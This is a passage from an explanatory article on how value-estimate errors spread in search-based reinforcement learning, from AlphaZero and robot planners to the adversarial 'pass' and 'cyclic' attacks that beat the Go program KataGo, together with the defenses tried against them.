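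In ordinary tic-tac-toe, where the program played perfectly despite its bad value estimates, Grupen and colleagues measured the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. On a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win), a squared error above 1 occurs only when the position is a win or a loss and the estimate has the wrong sign. The errors formed one cluster above 1 and another above 3.5, where the estimate almost equaled the value of the opposite result.

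The network's errors were largest in positions it rarely visited. To see how accurate it could become without such positions, Grupen and colleagues trained another version that began each game from a random legal position, so that it visited every position many times. The largest errors disappeared. This is a direct test of the visiting condition, because both versions used the final result as the value target and only the starting positions differed.

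Random starting positions do not work in larger games, where no program can visit everything. The remedy that Grupen and colleagues propose has two parts:

- During training, the program sometimes picks its move by looking one step ahead with the value estimate, instead of using the search. The games then go to positions that the value estimate likes, and their results test it there.
- For each position in a game, the program generates rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped versions, and adds to the training data the one whose value estimate differs most from the original's. The true value of this version follows from the original, so the network gets a correct label for a position that it may never have reached.

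Both parts provide real outcomes for positions that ordinary self-play neglects. In tic-tac-toe, the average error in positions the network had to generalize to fell from 1.44 to 0.64, which the paper's summary describes as a reduction of up to 50%. The share of positions with a squared error above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%.

To find misjudged positions in the larger games, Grupen and colleagues had the trained program play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move to which its search gave the lowest probability. They then collected the endgame positions where the squared value error was above 1.

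| | 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged endgame positions found | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average squared value error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Average squared value error with the remedy | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Policy–value misalignment, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| Policy–value misalignment with the remedy | 0.327 | 0.425 |

The largest reported drop in misalignment was 76%, on the 4×4 board. The remedy did not slow training, and in Connect Four the program reached optimal play sooner on average.

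These comparisons probably overstate the remedy's benefit somewhat. The positions were included in the test because plain AlphaZero had misjudged them, so almost any other program would look better on them, for much the same reason that the winner in the optimizer's curse looks worse on a second measurement. This is less of a concern for the 4×4 board, where three separately trained AlphaZero programs had all misjudged the positions.

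The misalignment figures can also be above zero when the search and the value estimates are both correct. They measure the KL divergence between the distribution of the search's visits and a second distribution, which gives each move a probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the value estimate of the position it leads to. Because v stays between -1 and 1, there is a limit to how much probability the second distribution can give the best move. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, perfect value estimates would give the winning move only 55%, so a search that rightly gives it 100% would have a misalignment of 0.59. The version with random starting positions had the most accurate value estimates but more misalignment than plain AlphaZero, and this effect may be part of the reason.

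### Does this count against inheritance?

In many of the tic-tac-toe positions, the policy picked the winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss. If the policy had simply inherited the value estimate's errors, it should have gone wrong in these positions too.

The search chooses a move using the value estimates of the positions that follow, not the estimate of the current position. In a small game, many of these later positions end the game, so the rules supply their scores. If a winning move is available in tic-tac-toe, every visit to it returns exactly +1. A policy trained on such searches therefore learns partly from the rules, regardless of the value estimates.

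For the same reason, the result implies less about larger games. An 800-simulation search in the opening of a game of Go almost never reaches the end, so nearly all its scores come from the value estimate, and errors in that estimate are much more likely to change the chosen move. Half a million games of tic-tac-toe left some of its roughly 5,500 legal positions unvisited, and in Go almost all positions go unvisited. The study is good evidence that policies don't always inherit value errors, but small games probably understate how often they do. The study also did not trace individual value errors through the search into the policy, so it doesn't show how many of the policy's mistakes were copied from the search.

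### When a planner gathers the data

Errors in value estimates are harder to correct in robot control. A walking robot receives a stream of rewards for moving at the right speed or staying upright, rather than a final result, so its value estimate is usually trained on bootstrapped targets. In several leading systems, the value estimate also describes a different policy from the one that moves the robot.

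TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2023, is the usual point of comparison. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward for a given action. It then chooses actions with a planner, a search over short sequences of continuous actions. In a typical configuration, the planner does the following at every time step:

1. It draws 512 sequences of three actions, 24 of them from the policy.
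2. It scores each sequence by adding the three rewards that the world model predicts to the discounted value estimate of the state at the end.
3. It shifts its sampling towards the 64 best sequences and draws again, for six iterations in total.
4. The robot carries out the first action only, and the planner starts over.

TD-MPC2 trains its policy to output the action with the highest estimated value, not to imitate this search. The value target is one real reward plus the discounted value of the action the policy would take next.

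Suppose the value estimate greatly overrates a violent leg movement. The policy learns to propose it, and its inflated value enters the target for the previous state, then for the state before that. In a board game, the program would play the overrated move and lose, and the loss would count against the estimate. Here, the planner looks three steps ahead and may find that other sequences earn more. If so, the robot doesn't make the movement, and no real reward corrects the estimate. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) calls this policy mismatch, meaning that the system evaluates its targets at actions that the planner has hardly explored.

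*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a world of six states, including two endpoints. The value estimate overrates the worse endpoint. When a planner starts on the left, its search finds enough real reward to lead it to the better endpoint every time, so it never visits the worse one and the error remains. If it later starts on the right, the same error misleads it. A policy that followed the value estimate would have gone to the overrated endpoint and corrected the estimate on its first visit.

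They then measured the error in TD-MPC2 by letting the policy act without the planner for 100 episodes and comparing its actual returns with the value estimate:

| Task | Numbers in each action | Error of the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, slide task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

All four are overestimates. In the last case, a policy that actually earned 10 would have a value estimate of about 226. The number of action dimensions could plausibly be the cause, since a larger action space contains more untried actions, but four tasks that differ in many ways can't establish this.

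A robot can still do fairly well with such estimates, because the planner relies on them less than a greedy policy would. With three steps of lookahead and γ = 0.99, the bounds that Lin and colleagues use imply that a given value error can do about a third as much harm to the planner as to a policy that looks one step ahead. The lookahead therefore limits the harm from the error but also keeps the error from being corrected. In tic-tac-toe, search also hid the faults of the value estimate, but the program could still learn the results of the moves it preferred.

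Lin and colleagues argue that random variation mostly won't bring the robot to the overrated actions, because the errors spread and push the policy and the planner further apart. They prove an upper limit on the performance gap between the two. But with their settings, this limit includes the previous round's gap multiplied by about 66, so it permits runaway growth without showing that growth occurs. Their measurements are more informative. On the humanoid running task, the error with a one-step planner grew almost linearly for two million steps. With three steps of lookahead, it grew faster at first and then slowed.

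*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) better isolates the planner's effect. It takes a learning system called MR.Q, whose policy normally collects its own data, and lets a planner choose the actions instead. That change alone led to overestimated values in nearly every environment, and performance improved only in Ant, where the overestimation was smallest. The estimates were compared with the planner's real returns, so they were too high even for the program that was controlling the robot. A modified version, MRS.Q, keeps the planner but overestimates far less, so planning does not have to cause this much overestimation.

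Agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings are the extreme case, since they can never try anything out. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports that such agents develop a pronounced gap between their imagined and actual returns, and attributes it to the lack of self-correction. The damage varies by task, and in one task with a four-legged robot, overestimated values seemed to harm the agent's performance less.

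### Training the policy on the planner's choices

TD-MPC2's policy learns directly from the value estimate, so its results do not show a policy inheriting errors from search. They do provide a baseline for comparison with policies trained on search.

Lin and colleagues add a term to the policy's training that rewards it for staying close to the actions the planner chose. The change, which takes fewer than ten lines of code, greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks. Average performance at the end of training more than doubled across humanoid locomotion tasks, but improved only slightly on a set of dog and humanoid tasks from another benchmark. They also note that TD-MPC2's humanoids made exaggerated movements, consistent with its inflated values, while humanoids trained with their method moved more cautiously.

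One of their variants drops the value estimate from the policy's training, so the policy only imitates the planner. It performed nearly as well as the full method on the two tasks where they tried it. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from restricting the policy to actions for which real data exist, although the comparison measured only performance, not value error.

*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole system on imitation, following expert iteration. The policy learns to match the planner's distribution over actions, and the planner uses the policy to propose its next action sequences. Planning again for every training example would be too slow, so every tenth update the system replans only 20 stored examples and puts the results back into the data. It therefore replans 0.8% of the examples, compared with 99% or more in earlier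 systems of this type.

In TD-MPC2, the policy alone does much worse than the planner on difficult tasks, such as making a simulated dog run. In Wang and colleagues' system, the policy and planner perform almost equally well, so the robot could act without run-time search. Across seven difficult tasks, their system needed an average of 90,000 steps to reach a set score, while TD-MPC2 needed 360,000.

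In an ablation, Wang and colleagues found that performance did not improve when they used the imitating policy only to propose sequences to the planner, but it did when they also used that policy to compute the value targets. They infer that the value estimates became more accurate, but they did not compare them with real returns. They also explain the original fault differently from Lin and colleagues. They point out that a value estimate for a weak policy is a poor guide for a strong planner. If accurate for the weak policy, such an estimate would be too low for the planner rather than too high. Both faults could be present, and imitation would help with either.

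In these systems, training on search results made the value estimates better in the one case where researchers measured them, the opposite of what we would expect if the policy simply inherited errors. The planner's choices can still contain errors, because it uses the value estimate at the end of every sequence. But the robot carries out those choices and records the rewards, so the data can contradict an error that the policy copies from the planner, whereas the robot may never try an overrated action that the policy finds for itself.

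Later work finds several limits to this. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the stored data come from a mixture of old policies, so the value estimate becomes unreliable again if the current search moves far from them. *Fast World Planner* (2026) objects that existing methods align the policy with the planner one action at a time, although the planner plans whole sequences. However, *Dream-MPC* (2026) notes that the many random sequences the planner draws help it explore regions that the value estimate underrates, which seems to correct some of the errors.

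Another option is to change the value target. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) uses the real rewards from the planner's recorded trajectory for as long as the recording lasts, and the learned model only after that. More of the target then comes from what actually happened, which makes it closer to AlphaZero's target, the final result of the game.

### Distilled search for robots in 2026

Two papers from late 2026 apply expert iteration to robots that handle objects, and in both a physics simulator supplies outcomes during training. Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*, teach a robot arm to pack a shelf or stack objects, starting from a policy that has only seen single pick-and-place moves. A Monte Carlo tree search tries out sequences of placements in the simulator. The value target for an action is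 the share of the endings explored below it in which the task succeeded:

y = successful endings / all visited endings

A program determines success by checking the object positions, so the target contains no learned estimate. However, the target still depends on what the search explored. As Saha and colleagues say, it estimates the success achievable with search, which is likely to be too optimistic for a policy acting alone.

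Unusually, their policy learns every action that proved physically feasible, good or bad, rather than only those the search ranked highest. Ranking is left to the value estimate. The policy is therefore unlikely to learn to prefer an overrated action, though such an action can still influence which situations the search explores and the policy trains on. Because the policy doesn't rank actions, the finished robot still needs the value estimate. It samples a batch of actions from the policy and carries out the one with the highest estimate, which is best-of-n selection without any lookahead.

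On 15 shelf-packing tasks that it had not trained on, the policy alone succeeded 13.3% of the time before distillation, 20.0% after one round and 46.7% after two. Using the value estimate to choose among the second-round policy's proposals raised success to 80.0%. When Saha and colleagues kept the first-round policy and replaced only the value estimate with the second-round version, success rose from 40.0% to 66.7%. Heavy exploitation of errors in the value estimate should have made choosing by value unhelpful or harmful. Instead it helped a lot, although the rise from 40.0% to 66.7% represents only four more tasks.

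The reported value error averages 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure compares the estimates with the search's own targets during training, not with how often the robot succeeds after the actions it selects, which is where an optimizer's curse would show up.

*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses best-of-n selection as the search. A simulated robot unloads four boxes from a truck. The policy proposes several actions, and the simulator runs the first 20 time steps of each and discards those that fail. The system ranks the rest by the simulated reward plus a value network's estimate of what will follow. In each round, a best-of-100 search solves 1,000 new problems, and the policy and the value network train on the results.

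Chew Chia and colleagues focus on how varied the policy's proposals are. They compare two starting policies trained on the same total amount of data, one with a single recorded action per situation and the other with ten. The more varied policy unloaded trucks faster as the rounds went on, but its success rate fell slightly in the later rounds. They attribute the drop to imperfect imitation and shrinking variety.

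Another version added noise to the policy's input processing when it acted, to create variety. The policy's success rate and speed fell in later rounds, and its movements became increasingly jerky, presumably because each round trained it on the imprecise actions of the one before. A fault therefore passed from search into the policy over repeated rounds, even though a simulator checked for failures, but no evidence links it to the value network in particular.

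Overrated actions could also have contributed to either decline. Chew Chia and colleagues measured success and speed but not value error, and only with the best-of-100 search running, so the results do not show how the policy would have performed alone. Comparing the value network's predictions for the selected actions with the rewards that followed in each round would show whether the search was increasingly choosing actions the network overrated.

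## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

Training like AlphaZero's corrects a misjudged position only if self-play reaches it. An opponent that can steer the game towards other positions may therefore find uncorrected errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Although beginners could beat this opponent, it won almost every game against KataGo.

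### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Usually this means it has two eyes, which are separate empty points that it surrounds. The opponent can't fill both at once, and a stone placed in only one would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even if its stones stay on the board until the end.

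A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side scores the points it occupies plus the empty points that only its own stones surround, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Human players normally agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them, but the rules in these experiments omit this step. Stones left on the board count as alive, except inside territory that would be safe even if its owner passed on every turn. A program that passes too early may score nothing for a large area because a few hopeless enemy stones are still in it.

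### An opponent trained to beat one program

David Wu's KataGo learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues attacked a KataGo network trained on about 57 million games. They estimate that the network plays like a weak professional when it uses its policy alone, and better than any human when it searches with more than about 128 visits per move.

Their opponent is an adversarial policy, which learns to make one particular system fail rather than to play well in general. It also trains by the AlphaZero method, with three changes.

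The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim, instead of against itself. It trains only on positions from its own turns, because training on the victim's turns would teach it to play like KataGo.

The search is different as well. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies from its own policy, since the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search uses the victim's network for this purpose:

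1. On the adversary's turns, the search picks a move by AlphaZero's usual rule.
2. On the victim's turns, it draws a move at random from the victim's policy.
3. When it reaches a new position, the adversary's own network evaluates it.

Suppose a move loses to one obvious reply, but KataGo's policy plays that reply only 5% of the time. An ordinary search would mostly explore the good reply and reject the move. The adversary's search would find that the move works 95% of the time and select it.

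This exactly predicts a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. Running the victim's full search at each of its turns would fix that, but would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits. Wang and colleagues mostly used the faster method.

The remaining change is a curriculum. The adversary's network starts with random weights and would lose practically every game against a strong victim, so it would learn little about how to win. It therefore first plays an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passes a threshold, initially 50%.

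The method requires the attacker to run KataGo's network on positions they choose, but they do not need access to its weights. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player. Its network is much smaller than KataGo's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's policy playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

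In a typical game, the adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo largely surrounds. KataGo would look far ahead to a human player. Then KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo scores nothing for the areas that still contain the adversary's stones.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last stone in each game, KataGo's value estimate was a chance of winning above 99.5%. The network also predicted an average win by 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

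The policy acted alone in these games, so the decision to pass was its own mistake. Both the policy and the value estimate misjudged these positions, which fits the definition of a shared blind spot. But the games don't show whether the policy learned the mistake from searches that relied on the value estimate.

A neural network can evaluate these positions correctly if it is trained on enough of them. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that KataGo misjudged these positions because they are so unlike those in its self-play games.

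The attack exposes a real error, but mainly about a technicality of scoring. Some people suspected that KataGo was just following the human custom of passing in a won position, but Wang and colleagues had switched off the optional settings that encourage this. KataGo had also trained on the scoring rules they used, though it trained on many rule sets, and Wu roughly estimated that these rules made up between a few percent and 20% of the data.

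The adversary was also easy to stop. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule that forbids KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule introduced a new weakness, because passing is correct in occasional standoffs where whichever side moves first loses its stones. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs.

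### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo. The new curriculum had 28 stages, from a small early network without search to the full network with 131,072 visits a move. It produced an adversary that won in a completely different way, by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that had formed a ring.

This adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the patched policy without search, and 95.7% when the patched KataGo used 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the patch had not created the weakness. The adversary still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

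The attack took more computation than the first one, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo, mostly because every training game is slow when the victim searches. The adversary needed fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo. An earlier version of the adversary had already reached a 94% win rate at 4,096 visits with about half the computation.

A Go expert on the team, Kellin Pelrine, analyzed one win in detail. The adversary played poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's value estimate was already above 90%. The rest of the attack took most of the game:

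- At move 20, the adversary began a small square group in one part of the board. Any strong player would have considered it dead.
- KataGo surrounded this group, and its surrounding stones eventually linked up into a ring.
- From move 74, the adversary slowly built its own wall around the outside of the ring, over more than 100 moves.
- At move 189, it closed off the last escape. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves and won by a huge margin.

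Pelrine thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one of the saving moves. One option is to capture the small group inside the ring, which gives the ring more room.

The adversary discovered this plan in stages. About 40% of the way through training, it was beating KataGo's policy by leading it into large groups that were short of liberties, many of which weren't rings. That attack almost never worked against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. Soon afterwards, the ring became its main method. Near the end of training, it began to regularly set traps in which the decisive mistake came several moves before the capture, and its results against a searching KataGo then improved sharply.

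### What the value estimate showed during a game

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. By then, the ring may have been impossible to save for many moves. In some games, the estimate swings repeatedly between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before settling on defeat. The adversary's estimate is less extreme and changes much more gradually.

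Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's predictions at 4,096 visits with the final results. In the games the adversary won, the prediction error stayed far above its level in ordinary self-play until 40 to 50 moves before the end.

These overestimates also affect how KataGo plays. A program that puts its chance of winning at 99% rates a move that saves the ring almost the same as a harmless move elsewhere. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online guide to playing the attack by hand, advises attackers not to worry if they seem to be losing the race for liberties. KataGo will usually play elsewhere, often making the slack moves typical of such programs when they are comfortably ahead.

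### Amateurs, human experts and other programs

One member of the research team, a novice at Go, beat the pass adversary by a wide margin and won two games against the cyclic adversary, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The public also played the cyclic adversary on an online Go server, where it had a rank of about 17 kyu, roughly a novice's level, after more than 2,300 games. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies. Even so, its losses to novices show that it does not beat KataGo by ordinary skill.

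Ratings such as Elo assume that playing strength is roughly transitive, so a player who beats a champion should also beat a beginner. But the adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, and still loses to beginners. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents therefore did not reveal this weakness.

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then played it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the same server, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

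The adversary itself transferred much less well. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. A 3.5% win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of about 580 points, but the gap between a novice and a superhuman program is far larger. The few wins are therefore good evidence that the other programs share the weakness. The win rates probably understate the weakness, because the adversary had never trained against these programs and its search was predicting a different opponent's moves. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on selected positions and found that their policies and value estimates all badly misjudged ring-shaped groups.

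Timbers and colleagues separately developed a similar attack at about the same time. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of games against a private copy of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits.

### Why a ring might confuse the network

In an online discussion of the attack, Wu proposed an explanation based on how KataGo's network passes information around the board. The network is convolutional, so in each layer every point receives information only from itself and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty has to move one step at a time through dozens of layers.

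Wu thinks the network learned to count liberties by passing running totals along connected stones. If a total of 3 arrives at a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network would pass a total of 4 to the next stone to the west. Other totals travel in the opposite direction at the same time. If the stones form a line or a branching shape, the network can add up the totals arriving at each stone from its different sides and get the right answer.

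On a ring, the totals never reach an end, so they keep circulating and count the same liberties again. Take an idealized group of 20 stones with three liberties, where each liberty touches only one stone. If the stones form a line, the totals stop changing after at most 19 steps, and every stone has the correct count of 3. If they form a ring, each stone has received a count of 3 from each direction after 20 steps, for a total of 6, and the total reaches 12 after 40 steps. A group close to capture would then appear to have plenty of liberties.

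To count correctly, the network would need to track which stones it had already included, which takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the simpler method is almost always right and training puts little pressure on the network to replace it. The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, correctly because they are extremely common and a few layers are enough to process the whole ring.

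Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. Even if some details are wrong, he expected the main reason to be a convolutional network combined with too few examples.

His best evidence comes from edited positions. In one, KataGo's stones surround an enemy group in a closed ring, and the network misjudges them. In two variants, the stones still surround an enemy group but don't form a closed ring, and the network no longer misjudges them. It makes no difference whether the liberties lie outside the surrounding stones or between them and the inner group. The failures appear specifically when the ring is closed, which answers the objection that KataGo can solve other problems involving liberties inside a group.

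Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In a position from a real game, they swapped the colour of one stone to break the ring. The swap altered the score by at most one point and left the best next move the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently. The network's internal activity was similar for both positions in the early layers, but at layer 26 a few channels differed across the whole board. In a control position whose ring was already broken, moving a stone did not affect these channels in the same way.

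These experiments establish quite firmly that the ring matters, but not that the network adds up liberties around it. Hand-written code already supplies liberty counts as part of the input to KataGo's network. The network still has to estimate how safe a group is and how many liberties it will have after further moves, so the overcounting would have to occur in those estimates.

Other evidence suggests that Go networks generally do not learn exact rules for liberties. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, cites positions in which the program fails to detect that a large group is one move from capture. The commenter concludes that such networks learn layers of heuristics that nearly always work.

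### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He chose the positions by hand and added contrasting versions, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within about two months, KataGo's policy and value estimate had changed greatly on many of these positions, which supports his view that KataGo had trained on too few of them.

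Against a network from May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won only about 6% of games when the network played without search, and none of 50 when the network used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but along the side of the board instead of in the corner.

The extra training used about half as much computation as training the original adversary, and the resulting win rate was much lower. Wang and colleagues guess from the trend that a win rate above 90% might take about nine times as much additional training. So the new positions made KataGo harder to beat but did not teach it to evaluate rings in general.

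### Three defenses against new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later KataGo networks and also tested two other defenses. They trained new adversaries against each defense, because a program can easily learn to beat an opponent that never changes.

| Defense | New attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the victim's |
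|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

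These visit counts are all enough for superhuman play except the one in the last row, where the program plays at about the level of the best humans.

The gift attack on the December 2023 network depends on the superko rule rather than a ring. The rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, in a shape where KataGo could normally capture one back. But the adversary has arranged the game so that recapturing would repeat an earlier position, which is illegal. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life.

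KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. But the rule very rarely changes which move is best, and in these positions the network's predictions stay the same when the rule setting changes. The policy and the value estimate both miss a danger only two or three moves away, though longer searches often find it.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from the newer cyclic attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic adversary that still beat the May 2024 network, using a larger, oblong ring.

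Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and defense, alternating between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, it usually learned to beat that adversary and all the earlier ones. It rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though these opponents were weak players.

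The next adversary found another version of the ring. The versions differ in the ring's size and position and in the shape of the stones inside it. A human can defend against all of them about equally easily, but what KataGo learned from one version did not reliably carry over to another. After the ninth round, the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

For a fairer test, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that took no part in the nine rounds, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on rings. It also learned a cyclic attack, this time with many of its own stones in atari (one move from capture). It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection when it searched for longer.

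Hardening KataGo against the attacks weakened its ordinary play. The original network won 66% of games against the hardened one at 4,096 visits. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many kinds of attack the program could train on.

The last defense, a vision transformer, tests part of Wu's explanation. In this kind of network, every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer, so the network does not have to relay liberty counts from stone to stone. Wu had said he didn't know whether such a network would have the same problem. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

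The transformer also misjudged rings. A cyclic adversary with further training won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

The compute figure in the table is high partly because this transformer had far less training than KataGo, and because the attacker's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. The additional training against the transformer took less compute than training the transformer itself. A larger or longer-trained transformer might do better, but convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness. The other part of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play, applies to both kinds of network.

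Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack is easy, but that none of the three defenses withstands an attacker that keeps learning. They also propose a robustness test that doesn't depend on the resources an attack requires. A program fails if an ordinary human player, taking over at the right moment, could consistently avoid the losing mistake. All three defended programs fail, because an amateur can find the right moves against these attacks almost every time.

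### Newer networks

Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network with a transformer block after every two convolutional blocks. They trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions in which a ring was already on the board. The adversary succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

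The network design therefore seems to affect how severe the weakness is, even if it is not the only cause. But Ju and colleagues tested the mixed network only against the original adversary and did not train a new one to attack it. KataGo had also learned to resist the original adversary, and new adversaries then beat it.

In 2026 Wu still counted ring-shaped groups among the problems that Go programs struggle with, according to Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo switched to a transformer design that summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis with KataGo, describes the new network as significantly stronger at the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. The announcement gives no results for cyclic attacks. Measuring the new network's resistance to them would require training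 an adversary against it, because every earlier defense looked much stronger against the old attacker than against a new one.

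## Did the search used in training cause the weakness in Go programs?

The attacks on KataGo exposed a blind spot shared by its policy and its value estimate. They don't show evaluator exploitation, because the adversary looks for KataGo's errors, while KataGo's own search misses the danger.

The training search could still be where the blind spot came from. An error about rings could have entered through the policy's training on search, through the value estimate's training on results, or through the layers they share. There are three main candidate causes:

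- Missing positions: self-play produces too few large rings for the network to learn about them.
- A cheap rule: the network learned a way of judging groups that works on almost everything except rings.
- Search pressure: the training search favoured moves that the value estimate overrated, and the policy learned to play them.

The weakness would be an inherited fault only if search pressure in training caused it. If that pressure were the main cause, networks trained without search should be much harder to beat in this way.

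### Missing positions and a cheap rule

The effect of adding ring positions to KataGo's training is good evidence that such positions were too rare before. Wu notes that a large ring whose safety is in doubt comes up only every few years in top professional play. His upper estimate of 0.1% of games would still put such rings in up to 57,000 of the 57 million games that trained the attacked network. But each of these games contributes very little to a training loss averaged over all 57 million.

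Unfamiliar positions alone are not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tried simple scripted opponents, including one that played random moves, one that played around the edge of the board and one that mirrored KataGo's moves. These games must have been very unlike self-play, yet none of the scripts worked well against the patched KataGo, even when it played without search. A position probably causes a serious error only if it is unfamiliar and the network's usual way of judging positions gives the wrong answer there. The simple rule would explain why rings are such a case.

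A comparison of KataGo's internal activity supports this. Wang and colleagues compared the original network with one that had trained on ring positions, and the largest differences in layer 26 were in the same few channels that respond when an edit breaks a ring. The policy and the value estimate both use these layers, so a single faulty feature could cause errors in both without either having learned them from the other.

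A network trained on more ring positions doesn't necessarily learn a better rule. During the nine rounds of attack and defense, new adversaries kept finding versions of the ring that worked. In the online discussion where Wu proposed his explanation, another commenter suggested that a network that cannot recognize rings in general might learn to treat them as dangerous in one corner, then lose to a ring in another. The lack of ring positions in training and the network's simple rule are therefore best seen as parts of one explanation, because the rule survives when exceptions are rare and is hard to replace even when they become common.

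This explanation does not depend on search, but search may still have contributed to the weakness. Ruling that out would require a comparison with systems trained without search.

### Self-play policies trained without tree search

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2019) studied attacks on simulated robots in which neither the attacker nor the victim used tree search. Each victim chose its movements directly from a policy, which other researchers had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze that policy and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, using ordinary reinforcement learning.

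In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

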